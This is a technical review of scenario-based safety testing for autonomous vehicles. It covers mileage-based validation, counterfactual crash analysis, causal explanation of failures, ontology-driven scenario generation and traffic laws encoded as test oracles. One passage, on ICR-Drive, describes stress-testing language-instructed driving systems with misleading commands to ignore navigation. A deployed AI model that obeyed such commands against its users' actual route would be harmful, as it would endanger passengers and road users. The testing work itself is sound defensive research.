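# Generating stress-test scenarios for autonomous systems from safety rules, compared with expert-written counterfactual tests

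## Scenarios, safety invariants and counterfactual tests

An autonomous system acts without a person choosing each action. Examples include a driverless taxi, a self-steering ship, and a language-model agent that settles refund requests for a bank. Before such a system goes into service, somebody has to find out how it behaves in situations where a mistake would hurt people or cost them money. Engineers call the vehicle or program they are testing the "system under test."

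Domain experts can write test scenarios one at a time, or a program can generate thousands in minutes from a description of the domain that specifies what may vary, what the law and physics allow, and what must never happen. Whether the program saves effort overall depends on how much work goes into the description and on who reads the thousands of results.

### Why distance driven is weak evidence

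The obvious way to test a car is to drive it. For common crashes this works. For deaths it mostly does not, because deaths are so rare per mile. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research institute RAND, worked out how far a test fleet would have to go. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. If a car has a failure rate of F per mile, the chance that it drives n miles without a failure is (1 − F)^n. Choose n so large that a car at the human rate would have only a 5% chance of a clean record. A clean record over that distance is then evidence, at 95% confidence, that the car is at least as safe as that rate. Solving for n, with C as the confidence level, gives

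n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F)

which comes to 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

That estimate assumes the best case, in which nobody dies. To estimate a fatality rate near the human one to within 20%, testers would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) repeated the calculation with Bayesian methods, which start from a prior belief about the failure rate and update it as miles accumulate. The required mileage was prohibitively high for every prior it compared.

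Ten years later, the American robotaxi operator Waymo has nearly driven the first of those distances, with 271.3 million miles logged without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Its injury crash rate is clearly lower than that of human drivers in the same areas, at 0.67 per million miles against 3.77. Far fewer miles are enough to show a difference in crashes overall. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) covers an independent study that found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles. But Waymo still has not driven enough to show a statistically significant difference in deaths. At the national rate for human drivers, about three deaths would be expected in 271 million miles, which is too few to support much of a conclusion.

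The evidence also arrives late. Waymo's total pools many software releases, and the company warns that splitting it by release would weaken the statistics. It uses a safety case, a structured argument with evidence, to decide whether a new release is ready, and uses the crash figures afterwards as a check. Tests by distance have a similar problem. The international standard ISO 21448 has a stopping rule that amounts to the RAND formula. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains that if the car does something hazardous before completing the distance, the engineers may have to change the system and start a new test. The distance also counts only if the routes cover the relevant hazards well enough. For example, a quarter of a billion miles on dry motorways would not show how the car responds to children stepping out between parked cars.

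Liu and Feng (2024) argue in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that ordinary driving data contain very little information about safety-critical events, and even less as the car improves. Purpose-built test scenarios can be run without waiting for such events to occur, but Liu and Feng are not sure that these scenarios solve the problem, since many existing methods can handle only short segments of driving with few moving objects.

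The expense of validating highly automated cars by distance driven moved the field toward testing them in chosen situations, a shift that Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, date to 2017. Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, called validation by distance economically unacceptable and proposed varying the situations on purpose instead. Much of the testing happens in simulation, where a crash hurts nobody and the same situation can be repeated exactly. Schütt, Ransiek and colleagues (2023), in *1001 Ways of Scenario Generation for Testing of Self-driving Cars*, note that since August 2022 European Union rules for assessing automated driving systems have included a minimum set of traffic scenarios, where relevant to the system's operating domain. The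 operating domain, called the operational design domain in the driving literature, is the set of conditions in which the makers intend the system to work, such as city streets below 60 km/h without snow.

### From a sentence to a test that can run

A scene is a snapshot of the road, the weather and what everyone on the road is doing. A scenario describes a sequence of scenes over time in which the system under test has to act.

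Menzel and colleagues distinguished three levels of detail in scenarios. A functional scenario is a description in words, which experts can read and argue about. A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and gives each a range. In their example, a car follows a truck round a motorway bend. The bend becomes a radius, the lanes get widths, and "follows" becomes a condition that the truck's position along the lane is greater than the car's. A concrete scenario gives every parameter one value, and only concrete scenarios can be run. A logical scenario with continuous ranges contains infinitely many concrete scenarios, so somebody has to choose which values to try. Here, a scenario family means all the concrete scenarios that one set of parameters, values and constraints allows.

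Take an automatic emergency braking system, the kind that brakes a car when the driver does not. It meets a crossing pedestrian. (The numbers that follow are illustrative and come from no official test protocol.) An expert might write:

> A car drives at 50 km/h along a straight street on a dry day. When it is 20 metres away, an adult steps out from behind a parked van on the right and crosses at 5 km/h.

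That is already close to a concrete scenario. Suppose the system takes half a second to react and then slows the car by 7 metres per second every second. The car travels 6.9 metres before braking starts and needs another 13.8 metres to stop, or 20.7 metres in all. It has only 20 metres, so it reaches the pedestrian's line at about 11 km/h.

A scenario with fixed parameters can still have different outcomes, which the early definitions did not make clear. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen et al., 2025) distinguishes the concrete scenario before execution, which gives a starting scene and leaves the actors' behaviour open, from the concrete scenario after execution, which is the full history of what happened. Here, "concrete scenario" means the first and "run" means the second. Two releases of the braking software can start from the same concrete scenario and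 produce quite different runs.

The expert then asks what would have happened if the car had been slower. At 40 km/h, the same system needs 14.4 metres and stops with 5.6 metres to spare. A counterfactual test like this one changes one or a few facts in a reference situation and checks whether the behaviour or the outcome changes. Here the outcome changes, which suggests that speed is part of the explanation.

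Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, use counterfactual questions to assess whether the decisions of a car that hit a pedestrian were consistent with an intention to harm. Their analysis takes place after an accident, but the technique also applies to testing before release. In their example, an expert asks whether things would have differed had the car driven slower, had the pedestrian been visible earlier, or had the road conditions been different. They add that posing such questions by hand is a lot of work for the expert.

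Part of that burden is deciding what stays the same. "If the car had been slower" has two reasonable readings, which test different things. The pedestrian could still step out when the car is 20 metres away, or could step out at the same time as before, when a slower car would be further back. If the original car had been driving for four seconds by then, the slower one would be 31 metres away and would stop with almost 17 metres to spare.

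### What must never happen, and who decides

Judging how well a car did in a scenario requires criteria for pass and fail. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) gives the standard definition of a test case as a scenario together with such criteria. The procedure that applies them is called the oracle. It can be a few lines of code or a person watching a replay.

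A safety invariant is a condition that must hold at every moment of a run, for example that the moving car never comes within half a metre of a pedestrian. The condition must be exact for code to check it. Menzel and colleagues describe how a requirement in words, such as "keep a safe distance", becomes testable once someone states the distance in metres.

A system can easily satisfy an invariant by behaving badly. One that brakes hard whenever it detects a pedestrian, even one standing on the pavement, would satisfy this invariant but endanger the car behind. The suite therefore also needs a condition against braking without cause, and scenarios in which the pedestrian stays on the pavement.

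The other ingredient is domain rules, which describe the setting and can be used to derive scenarios or verdicts. Examples are traffic laws, physical limits such as the grip of wet asphalt and, for the bank's software agent, regulations on who may authorise a payment. Zhou and colleagues list rules and regulations among the inputs to scenario generation, along with ontologies, which are machine-readable descriptions of the things in a domain and their relations. Later sections describe how ontologies are turned into tests.

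### Eight rows, 9,720 tests

An input model lists the parameters, their allowed values and any constraints, and a program generates tests from it. Here is a small one for the pedestrian example.

| Parameter | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the car (km/h) | 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 | 5 |
| Distance when the pedestrian steps out (m) | 10, 15, 20, 25, 30, 40 | 6 |
| Walking speed (km/h) | 3, 5, 8 | 3 |
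| Pedestrian | adult, child | 2 |
| Direction | from the right, from the left | 2 |
| Light | day, dusk, night with street lamps | 3 |
| Road surface | dry, wet, icy | 3 |
| Obstruction | none, parked car, parked van | 3 |

Multiplying the numbers in the last column gives 9,720 scenarios, including the expert's scenario and its slower variant. The table also has rows for visibility and road surface, which the other two questions in Cano Córdoba and colleagues' example cover. In Schütt and colleagues' terms, an expert writing a counterfactual does scenario alteration by hand, starting from one concrete scenario and changing it, while scenario exploration starts from the ranges and searches inside them.

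Adding one more row with four values would bring the total to 38,880 combinations. Testers rarely want every combination. Covering arrays use far fewer tests while still including every combination of values for any two or three parameters.

Rules can also shrink the table. If the street has a 50 km/h limit, a program that applies traffic law would remove the 60 km/h value and leave 7,776 variants. This may be sensible for a driverless taxi that obeys the limit. It is a mistake for an emergency brake in a car with a human driver, because people speed and the brake is meant partly for those cases. The program can only make this distinction if someone specifies it. Knowledge about relations between parameters can also be lost. Menzel and colleagues' definition of a logical scenario allows conditions such as one vehicle being slower than another, but Neurohr and colleagues report that practitioners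 did not adopt such conditions and that the industry's standard format therefore left them out. Those who need them can write what Neurohr and colleagues call an abstract scenario, which states constraints in formal logic and leaves a program to find situations that satisfy them.

The table also covers only what someone thought to include. No row has a pedestrian who stops halfway and turns back, or one pushing a bicycle, so passing all 9,720 tests would not show how the system handles either.

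### Four costs

Testing involves four kinds of work, in proportions that differ between hand-written and generated suites. Writing is the time an expert spends on an individual scenario. Encoding the domain means choosing parameters, ranges, constraints and invariants and putting them in a form a program can use. Running takes mostly computer time, and Schütt and colleagues note that physics-based simulation can require so much computation that researchers train approximations that need less. Reviewing is the time people spend working out whether a failed run shows a fault in the system, in the simulator or in the test.

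Testing with n hand-written scenarios takes roughly n × (writing + running + reviewing) in total effort. Testing with a generated family takes the effort of encoding the safety rules, plus m runs, where m may be thousands of times n, plus a review of the k runs that need human attention. Generation saves effort if k stays small and encoding the rules takes less work than writing the scenarios by hand.

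In the example, k is not small. If each run lasts 20 seconds and the simulator works in real time, all 9,720 take 54 hours on one machine, which is a modest amount of computing time. Without an automatic oracle, a person who spends five minutes on each run would need 810 hours. With the half-metre invariant as the oracle, the person reviews only the failures. But on a dry road, in 8 of the 30 pairings of speed and distance, the car has too little room to stop whatever the software does after its half-second delay. Those pairings account for 864 of the 3,240 dry-road variants. If the pedestrian is still in the way in most of them, reviewing them could take up to 72 hours, much of it spent finding that the car could not physically have stopped in time.

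An expert can eliminate most of this with a better rule, such as one that judges these runs by how much the car slowed before impact. Writing that rule takes knowledge of braking, injuries and what a regulator will accept, so it is still expert work. It is done once for the whole family of scenarios instead of once per scenario, but an error in the rule spoils hundreds of verdicts. Later sections report how much effort this work took where people measured it. They all address when generating many scenarios from rules replaces expert work, and when it only moves that work into encoding and review.

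## Formal work on expert-written counterfactual tests

An expert who asks whether a slower car would have stopped in time is asking about causes. In the simplest case, late braking caused a crash if the crash happens when the car brakes late and does not happen when it brakes in time, with everything else unchanged. *'Put the Car on the Stand'* (Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, 2023) credits the philosopher David Lewis with popularising the notation for such "would have" statements, and the computer scientists Judea Pearl and Joseph Halpern with the standard mathematics for more complex cases. Researchers have built several testing methods on this theory. Some rely on an expert for every question, while others need little more than a simulator and a recorded failure.

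### Measuring intention in one crash

*Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025), a doctoral thesis at Graz University of Technology, turns such questions into a calculation. Its chapter on intention builds on the pedestrian-crash analysis by Cano Córdoba and colleagues.

The model is a Markov decision process. It lists the states the world can be in, the actions open to the car in each state, and the probability of each possible next state after each action. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every state, and the car's software enters the model as a policy. For any state, a program can then compute three probabilities that a collision will follow: P_max under the policy most likely to cause one, P_min under the policy least likely to, and P_car under the car's own policy. They give two measures:

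agency = P_max − P_min

intention quotient = (P_car − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

Suppose the most dangerous driver would hit the pedestrian with probability 0.8, the safest with probability 0.2, and this car with probability 0.65. The agency is 0.6 and the intention quotient is 0.75. A quotient near 1 means the car drives much as if it were trying to hit the pedestrian. When agency is low, the quotient is weak evidence, because the collision was about equally likely whatever the car did. The comparison leaves out unreasonable policies, such as stopping when no pedestrian is within 15 metres, because otherwise a car that never moves would always count as the safest.

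The analysis starts from a reference trace, the sequence of states that led to the collision. The trace's agency is the average agency of those states, and its quotient is an average that gives more weight to states with more agency. In the thesis's example, if the agency is at least 0.5, a quotient of at least 0.75 is evidence of intention and one of at most 0.25 is evidence against it. If the trace supports neither conclusion, the method adds counterfactual traces and averages over those too, until it reaches a verdict or a preset limit.

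### Three ways to produce the variants

Cano Córdoba describes three ways to produce these traces, each requiring less from an expert than the last. In the first, a person manually poses each question and translates it into a trace in the model.

A program can generate the variations if an expert first sorts the model's variables into two groups. "Integral" variables describe the event itself, such as the positions and speeds of the car and the pedestrian. "Peripheral" variables describe surroundings that stay the same during the event, such as the water on the road. The program keeps the integral values unchanged, draws new peripheral values from ranges the expert sets, and discards any trace that is impossible under the model.

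The least demanding option uses a measure of distance between states. The program accepts any possible trace that stays within a set distance of the original at every step. It can calculate this distance using the model's transition probabilities, so users don't need to know anything about roads. But this requires a lot of computation, and users may find it hard to see why two states count as close.

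Unlike the slower-car test, both automatic methods keep only traces that still end in the collision. These variants show how much the car could have done about it in slightly different surroundings.

In the thesis's traffic example, a parked truck hides a pedestrian from an approaching car, and a puddle weakens the brakes. The car hits the pedestrian. The reference trace has an intention quotient of 0.73 but an agency of only 0.18, which is too low for a verdict. The program then varies where the slippery stretch begins and ends, how slippery it is, how readily the pedestrian steps in front of cars, and whether the truck blocks the view. After a little over five minutes of computing, with 20 variants added, the quotient reaches 0.84 and the agency reaches 0.50, which is just high enough for a verdict of intentional behaviour.

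The verdict is correct, because Cano Córdoba had programmed this car to hit the pedestrian if it could. A cautious driver in the same scene scored 0.14. A reckless one that ignored the pedestrian stayed near 0.53, and the method stopped at its limit of 100 traces without reaching a verdict. This is more a demonstration than a validation, since the same person wrote the crash and the drivers and picked the thresholds. The method also needs an accurate model of the street, and someone must translate the car's software into a policy. Even then, it can mistake a fault for intent. Cano Córdoba notes that a car that misreads 30 km/h signs as 80 would appear to be speeding on purpose.

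### Which fact made the difference

Judson and colleagues give an example in which a self-driving car without right of way sees another car signal a right turn. It enters the junction, the other car goes straight on, and they crash. The self-driving car may have reasonably trusted the signal. It may have been impatient and ignored the risk. Or somebody may have built it to cause crashes, perhaps for insurance fraud. All three kinds of driver would have acted the same way at this junction, but two questions about what they would have done in different circumstances tell them apart.

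| Driver | Could a different signal have made it wait? | Had it arrived first, with the other car not signalling, would it have waited? |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | Yes | No |
| Impatient | No | No |
| Seeking crashes | No | Yes, to lure the other car in front of it |

A tester can answer both questions by repeating this event with a different signal or order of arrival, but not by measuring a crash rate over thousands of junction scenarios.

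Some large suites do contain the necessary comparisons. If testers run all 9,720 combinations in the earlier pedestrian table, every failing test has neighbours that differ from it in a single value. Covering arrays leave out most of those neighbours, because they save runs by changing many values from one test to the next. When a covering array finds a failure, testers usually need follow-up counterfactual tests to learn which value mattered.

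Judson and colleagues' tool, soid, can also handle a range of values in one question. An investigator replaces a recorded value, such as the other car's position of 1.376, with a range from 1.0 to 1.5, then asks whether the car *might* have waited for some value in that range or *would* have waited for every value. A theorem prover works out the answer from the program's code, so a yes to the "would" question holds for the whole range, not only for a sample. The proof covers the car's decision at that moment but doesn't predict how other road users respond, and it takes more computing than ordinary testing.

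Counterfactual tests cannot measure how often a system fails. In the pedestrian example, the variants were drawn evenly from ranges that Cano Córdoba chose, regardless of how often real streets are that wet, so 0.84 is not a failure rate. The tests also need a starting event, such as a simulated failure or a reconstructed crash, and they cover only variations on that event, so a car could pass every variant of one crash and still fail in a different situation, such as at a roundabout.

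### Removing obstacles until the crash goes away

A tester who changes one fact at a time can miss a cause. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a simulated car crashes on a track with numbered obstacles. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to cause the crash on an otherwise empty track, and so are 1, 5 and 6. The car therefore still crashes if only obstacle 3 is removed, and a tester might wrongly conclude that obstacle 3 played no part. Removing 1 and 3 together prevents the crash.

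A set like 3, 5 and 6 is a *sufficient* explanation because it reproduces the failure by itself and no smaller part of it does. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026) had already applied this idea to computer-controlled machines. Engineers can keep the obstacles in such a set and vary the rest to look for more examples of the same fault, but they have to run each new scene because an extra obstacle might steer the car away from the crash. A *necessary* explanation, like 1 and 3, is a set whose removal changes the outcome, when removing any smaller part of it does not. It shows engineers what to change to avoid the failure.

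Finding such sets by brute force is slow. If there are 19 obstacles and the one the car hits has to stay, there are 262,144 possible sets to remove. Yaacov and colleagues' program first tries 50 random removals. It gives an obstacle a score of 1 if removing it alone changed the outcome, 1/2 if removing it with one other did, and so on. It then removes obstacles in order of score until the outcome changes, and drops from the set any that didn't need to be removed. Across 15 tracks in two driving simulators, this took between 52 and 2,305 simulation runs, depending on the track and the number of obstacles, while trying sets in order of size took between 159 and 3,169. The saving was large on some tracks but only about 5% in one setting. A changed outcome isn't always safe, because a crash into a different obstacle counts as a different outcome under the definition.

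*Towards Counterfactual Explanation and Assertion Inference for CPS Debugging* (Ghazal, Yusuf and Gaaloul, 2026) describes DeCaF, a tool that changes input signals, such as throttle and brake, instead of removing objects. DeCaF learns from earlier runs which inputs tend to pass, proposes one close to the failing input, and checks it in the simulator. On 402 failing tests of a gearbox, a cruise control and a line of five cars, its best configuration found a passing variant for 82% on average, compared with 55% for the better of two random searches.

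Yaacov and colleagues compared their method with DeCaF and random search, allowing each 400 simulation runs. In the simpler simulator, both their method and random search always found a variant that avoided the original crash, but random search's variants were further from the original scene. On one track with 19 obstacles, the average distance was 1.03 for random search, 0.67 for DeCaF and 0.42 for their method. So it can be easy to find some change that prevents a crash, but a small change is harder to find and more useful for identifying the cause. *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) takes this further with a score that also depends on how far each obstacle would have to move.

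### Making a safe scene dangerous

Counterfactual generation can also start from a drive in which nothing went wrong. *CounterScene* (Jing, Hao and colleagues, 2026) identifies the road user whose behaviour kept a scene safe, such as a driver who gave way, and changes only that one. Where two paths cross, it scores each candidate by its speed relative to the test car, divided by the sum of half a second and the gap between their arrival times, so a fast vehicle that would arrive at almost the same time as the test car scores highest. A generative traffic model then steers that vehicle toward the crossing point and closes the time gap, while the other road users respond as the model predicts.

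Jing and colleagues tested CounterScene on 100 recorded scenes from nuScenes, a public driving dataset. Over 8 to 10 seconds, its collision rate was 22.7%, against 12.3% for CCDiff, the rival method whose traffic stayed closest to the recordings, and 15.3% for STRIVE, the rival with the most collisions. CounterScene's traffic also stayed closer to the recordings than either rival's. Every method generated 16 versions of each scene and kept the most dangerous, so these percentages don't estimate how often a car would crash. A collision also doesn't necessarily reveal a fault in the driving software, because the altered vehicle may make the collision unavoidable.

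CounterScene's choice of road user had little effect on collisions. With the same traffic model and steering, the collision rate was 11.0% with its choice and 10.0% with a random one. Its choice improved realism more clearly, with an average deviation from the recordings of 0.72 against 1.02. The scoring formula does not check whether changing another road user's behavior would also have caused the crash, so "causal" has a weaker meaning here than in Yaacov and colleagues' work. On a second dataset, nuPlan, CounterScene produced fewer collisions than CCDiff within 3 seconds (5.4% against 14.1%) and the same share within 7 seconds (40.2%), again with more realistic traffic.

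### Changing only the words

Some experimental driving systems follow written directions. *ICR-Drive* (Hamid, Cui and Liang, 2026) changes only the wording of these directions and keeps the simulated route, weather, traffic density and random seed the same. Each route has 32 variants, eight in each of four families. "Proceed ahead and make a left turn" might become "Just up ahead, take a left" (a paraphrase) or "Make a turn up ahead" (vague). Noisy variants add typos or odd capitals, and misleading ones are orders to ignore the navigation and turn right.

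The table gives average driving scores for two published systems, LMDrive and BEVDriver. The score combines how much of the route the car completes with penalties for collisions and traffic violations, and higher is better.

| Wording | LMDrive, short routes | BEVDriver, short routes | LMDrive, full routes | BEVDriver, full routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.4 | 70.2 | 35.6 | 48.9 |
| Paraphrase | 55.5 | 61.2 | 40.8 | 43.3 |
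| Vague | 55.2 | 60.4 | 28.5 | 31.3 |
| Noisy | 56.0 | 69.7 | 45.1 | 42.8 |
| Misleading | 36.8 | 37.7 | 31.2 | 34.7 |

On the full routes, paraphrases and typos made LMDrive score higher. This is still a failure of robustness, because instructions with the same meaning should lead to similar driving. The variants in the table come from hand-made templates, and the noisy ones raised the score by 9.4 points. When the language model GPT-4o wrote the noisy instructions instead, the score fell by 5.0 points. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs, which repeated runs with the original wording would measure.

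Hamid and colleagues class the vague family of instructions as preserving the goal, but "Make a turn up ahead" does not specify a direction. If a car turns right, the score used as the oracle penalises it for leaving the route, even though it followed the instruction.

### What people still write

Programs now produce most of the variants, but people still make many of the decisions behind them. Hamid and colleagues wrote the templates and the prompt that tells GPT-4o what each family means, and Jing and colleagues wrote the danger formula. For an obstacle course, somebody has to decide which parts of the scene a program may remove and which crashes count as the same. Judson and colleagues deliberately leave the questions to an expert. A program could be limited to situations similar to the real one, but they expect that a good measure of similarity may be extremely difficult to define for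 complex physical and social settings.

Language models can do part of this work. In *Bug2Scenario* (2026), a language model reads the record of one failure in driving software, proposes a cause, and lists the conditions that new scenarios should preserve. The researchers treat its answer as a hypothesis and check a small set of examples by hand before applying the prompt to more failures. They do not use the model to judge whether a generated scenario is correct.

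Rule-based generation should therefore be compared with an expert who picks a failure, chooses a few facts to vary and uses a program to generate the variants. A study that compares it only with scenarios people wrote one at a time is likely to overstate how much expert work it saves.

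## Formal work on turning domain rules into scenario families

An expert who writes variations of a crash by hand draws on unwritten knowledge. For example, the expert knows that parked vans can hide children, that wet roads lengthen braking distances, and that a car turning right has to let people cross. A program can use this knowledge only after someone writes it in a form the program can process.

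Domain rules for driving are often expressed as an ontology. Zipfl, Koch and Zöllner (2023) describe the usual process in *A Comprehensive Review on Ontologies for Scenario-based Testing*. The ontology supplies the input model, a combinatorial algorithm generates a large suite of scenarios from it, and engineers fill in the details and keep the critical ones.

### An ontology for emergency braking

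Klück, Li and colleagues (2023), in *An empirical comparison of combinatorial testing and search-based testing*, used the test protocols of Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, to build an ontology for testing automatic emergency braking. The protocols describe seven classes of scenario. In three, the test car comes up behind a vehicle that is stationary, moving steadily or braking. In the other four, it meets a pedestrian: an adult crossing from the far side, an adult crossing from the near side, a child stepping out from behind an obstruction, or an adult walking along the road ahead.

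Formally, the ontology has seven parts, (C, A, D, ω, R, τ, ψ).

| Part | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| C | concepts | the test car, other vehicles, pedestrians |
| A | attributes | starting speed, position, type |
| D | values | adult, child |
| ω | which attributes each concept has, and their values | a pedestrian is an adult or a child |
| R | pairs of related concepts | scenario and pedestrian |
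| τ | the kind of relation, "has a" or "is a kind of" | a scenario has pedestrians |
| ψ | the smallest and largest number of parts | zero to two pedestrians |

None of the seven Euro NCAP classes puts a braking car and a pedestrian in the same scene. The ontology allows one to three other vehicles together with zero to two pedestrians, so a generated scene can contain both. The program contributes these new combinations, but the objects and value ranges still come from expert-written tests.

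### Converting it into tests

*Ontology-based test generation for automated and autonomous driving functions* (Li, Tao and Wotawa, 2020) presents two algorithms that convert an ontology into an input model, and compares them on ontologies of different sizes. The algorithm that Klück and colleagues use gathers each concept's variables, values and constraints into the concept above it, until all of them are in a single list at the top.

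A much smaller, illustrative ontology shows how this works. A scenario has one test car and up to two pedestrians. The car travels at 20, 40 or 60 km/h. Each pedestrian is an adult or a child and comes from the left or the right. Conversion produces six variables, where NULL means the pedestrian does not exist.

| Variable | Values |
|---|---|
| Number of pedestrians | 0, 1, 2 |
| Speed of the car (km/h) | 20, 40, 60 |
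| Pedestrian 1, type | adult, child, NULL |
| Pedestrian 1, side | left, right, NULL |
| Pedestrian 2, type | adult, child, NULL |
| Pedestrian 2, side | left, right, NULL |

Six variables with three values each make 729 combinations. Most are nonsense, such as a scene with no pedestrians in which pedestrian 2 is a child. Constraints remove them. One of the constraints is

number of pedestrians = 1 ⇒ (pedestrian 2 type = NULL and pedestrian 2 side = NULL)

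Matching constraints for the other cases leave 63 scenarios: 3 without pedestrians, 12 with one and 48 with two. In Klück and colleagues' model, the algorithm automatically generates the same constraint, which sets seven attributes of the second pedestrian to NULL. Other constraints prevent two vehicles or two pedestrians from occupying the same spot.

A converter can also generate finished parts first and treat each as a single value. In the example, a pedestrian has 4 versions, a pair of pedestrians has 16, and a scene with two such pairs has 256. The number squares at every level, so this works only for shallow ontologies.

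A row such as "40 km/h, one pedestrian, child, from the right" is still an abstract test. A script has to specify a 3D figure for the child, a starting point in the simulated street and the moment the child starts walking. Klück and colleagues write the result as a file in a standard format and run it in an industrial simulator. Their oracle measures the time to collision, which is the time left before two objects hit each other if both keep their course and speed. A value close to zero counts as a crash. Their full model yields 978 tests if every pair of values must appear together in at least one test, and 21,418 if every triple must.

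### A constraint that removes too much

Suppose an engineer working on the small example notices that two pedestrians who come from the same side start at the same point and overlap. The right fix is to place them a metre apart. The quick fix, a constraint that forbids two pedestrians on the same side, would remove 24 of the 63 scenarios, including every one in which an adult and a child step out together. Braking software that follows the adult and loses track of the child would then pass.

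The test results would not reveal the mistake, because coverage figures normally count only the combinations that the constraints allow. A suite drawn from the remaining 39 scenarios could still reach 100% coverage. The opposite error, allowing an impossible scenario, is much easier to catch because it produces an absurd run that somebody investigates. An easy precaution is to have the program list what each constraint removes and have a second person read a sample.

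### A traffic law as a formula

The braking ontology describes what can be on the road. Traffic law adds what a driver must do there, and a law stated exactly can serve as an oracle. *LawBreaker* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2022) expresses Chinese traffic regulations in temporal logic, a formal language for conditions over time, and uses them to test Apollo, Baidu's driving software.

Article 38 of the regulations covers traffic lights. When the light is yellow, vehicles that have already crossed the stop line may continue. Slightly simplified, Sun and colleagues' version reads:

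always (yellow and at the stop line → within 2 time steps, speed > 0.5 km/h)

always (yellow and less than 3.5 from the stop line, but not yet at it → within 3 time steps, speed < 0.5 km/h)

Terms such as "the traffic light ahead" refer to the driver's surroundings, so the same formula works on any map. With the older tool that LawBreaker builds on, users had to identify each traffic light and write a new formula for every map.

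The article contains none of these numbers. Sun and colleagues chose them and let users change some of them. The choices affect the verdicts. If the 3.5 is in metres, a car that enters that stretch at 40 km/h just as the light changes will break the second formula, even though the car in the earlier braking example needed 14.4 metres to stop from that speed. The meaning also changes, because the article *permits* cars to go on green, while the formula *requires* them to go if nobody with priority is in the way. A car that sits at a green light therefore counts as breaking the law. Sun and colleagues class such cases as inefficiency, separate from dangerous behaviour.

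A program can also derive tests from the formula by splitting it into the different ways it can be broken. For example, the rule "always, if there is a stop sign or a red light ahead, the car stops" can be broken at a stop sign or at a red light, and a tester would want to see both. Sun and colleagues' program derived 82 such violations to use as targets, covering all the laws they could test. It starts by running 20 random variants of a scripted traffic scene. For each target it has not yet hit, it calculates a robustness value, which measures how close a run came to that violation. It then mutates and recombines the closest variants for 20 more generations.

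Apollo broke 14 of the 24 laws tested, and 173 of the generated tests ended in an accident. Sun and colleagues reran the tests behind each reported problem at least three times. Apollo received the true positions of everything around it, so vision errors did not affect the results. The guided search did only slightly better than random testing. Across six combinations of scene and software version, it hit an average of 16 to 25 of the 82 targets, while the same number of random tests hit 15 to 24. It was ahead in all six, by one to five targets. Some of the 82 targets may have been impossible to hit, since a vehicle cannot break an overtaking law in a scene with no overtaking.

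Sun and colleagues could express 57 of 60 relevant rules as formulas but could test only 24. One of the three they could not express, a duty to obey the instructions of ferry staff, was too vague. Most of the untestable rules needed something the simulator lacked, such as railway tracks, lights with arrows or a sensor for open doors. None of the 12 motorway rules could be tested.

Later work tries to reduce the need to write rules by hand. Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, describe formal traffic rules as labour-intensive, hard to scale and costly to maintain. Language models can derive requirements from the text of the law, but they often select irrelevant provisions or miss the ones that apply. Jian and colleagues tie the model's reasoning to a structured classification of traffic scenarios. In tests on Chinese law and 5,897 scenarios, this improved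 accuracy by 36.9% for obligations and 38.2% for prohibitions.

*LLM-Based Semantic Modeling and Cooperative Evolutionary Fuzzing for Traffic Violation Scenario Generation* (2026) introduces SLaFE, in which a language model turns traffic laws into constraints on scenarios before a search begins. SLaFE made Apollo break all ten of the regulations selected for the test. The best earlier tool made it break nine, and the others at most three. Ten regulations are too few to separate the top two tools, and Sun and colleagues had already listed 60.

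### Deriving the scene from the law

LawBreaker searches for violations within scenes that people scripted. Bruto da Costa, Irvine and colleagues (2024), in *Ontology-based Scenario Generation for Automated Driving Systems Verification and Validation*, derive the scene itself from the law. They work with the British Highway Code and the Vienna Convention, an international treaty on road traffic. In their notation a rule has this form:

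objects and conditions → what the car must or must not do

For example, if a car and a pedestrian are in the same lane, with the pedestrian in front, the car must not drive forward. To generate a test, the rule's condition and conclusion are swapped. The program starts with a car, a pedestrian, a lane and the statement that the car must not drive forward. A reasoner, software that works out what follows from an ontology and its rules, then concludes that the car and the pedestrian are in the same lane with the pedestrian in front.

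This is logically invalid, because a car may have to stop for other reasons, such as a red light. It still works for building scenes, because the original rule applies in every scene it produces. But it gives only the basic arrangement, so for a test at a pedestrian crossing, Bruto da Costa and colleagues had to assume a distance between car and pedestrian, and used a range of 10 to 20 metres. Someone also has to decide what the Highway Code means by a "suitable gap" for overtaking. The researchers translate the rules by hand and consider knowledge of automated driving essential for doing so.

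Rules about a sequence of actions give more than one scenario. Overtaking has conditions at each stage, such as a clear road ahead, nobody behind already overtaking, and room to move back in. For a rule with n conditions, the method produces one scenario in which all of them hold and n scenarios in which exactly one fails. These are counterfactual tests derived from the text of a law rather than from a crash. If a car overtakes in the first scenario and also when somebody behind is already overtaking, the tester knows which condition it failed to respond to. In their case studies, Bruto da Costa and colleagues describe scenarios but do not run a driving system in them.

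### Languages for scenario families

Each scenario must be written in a format the simulator can execute, and OpenSCENARIO is the driving industry's standard. An OpenSCENARIO file contains a storyboard divided into acts, manoeuvres and events, and each event starts when a condition is met. In one scenario from *One Ontology to Rule Them All* (Bogdoll, Guneshka and Zöllner, 2022), dense fog appears once the car has travelled a certain distance. Klück and colleagues' generator converts every test into its own OpenSCENARIO file, producing 978 files for a family of 978 scenarios.

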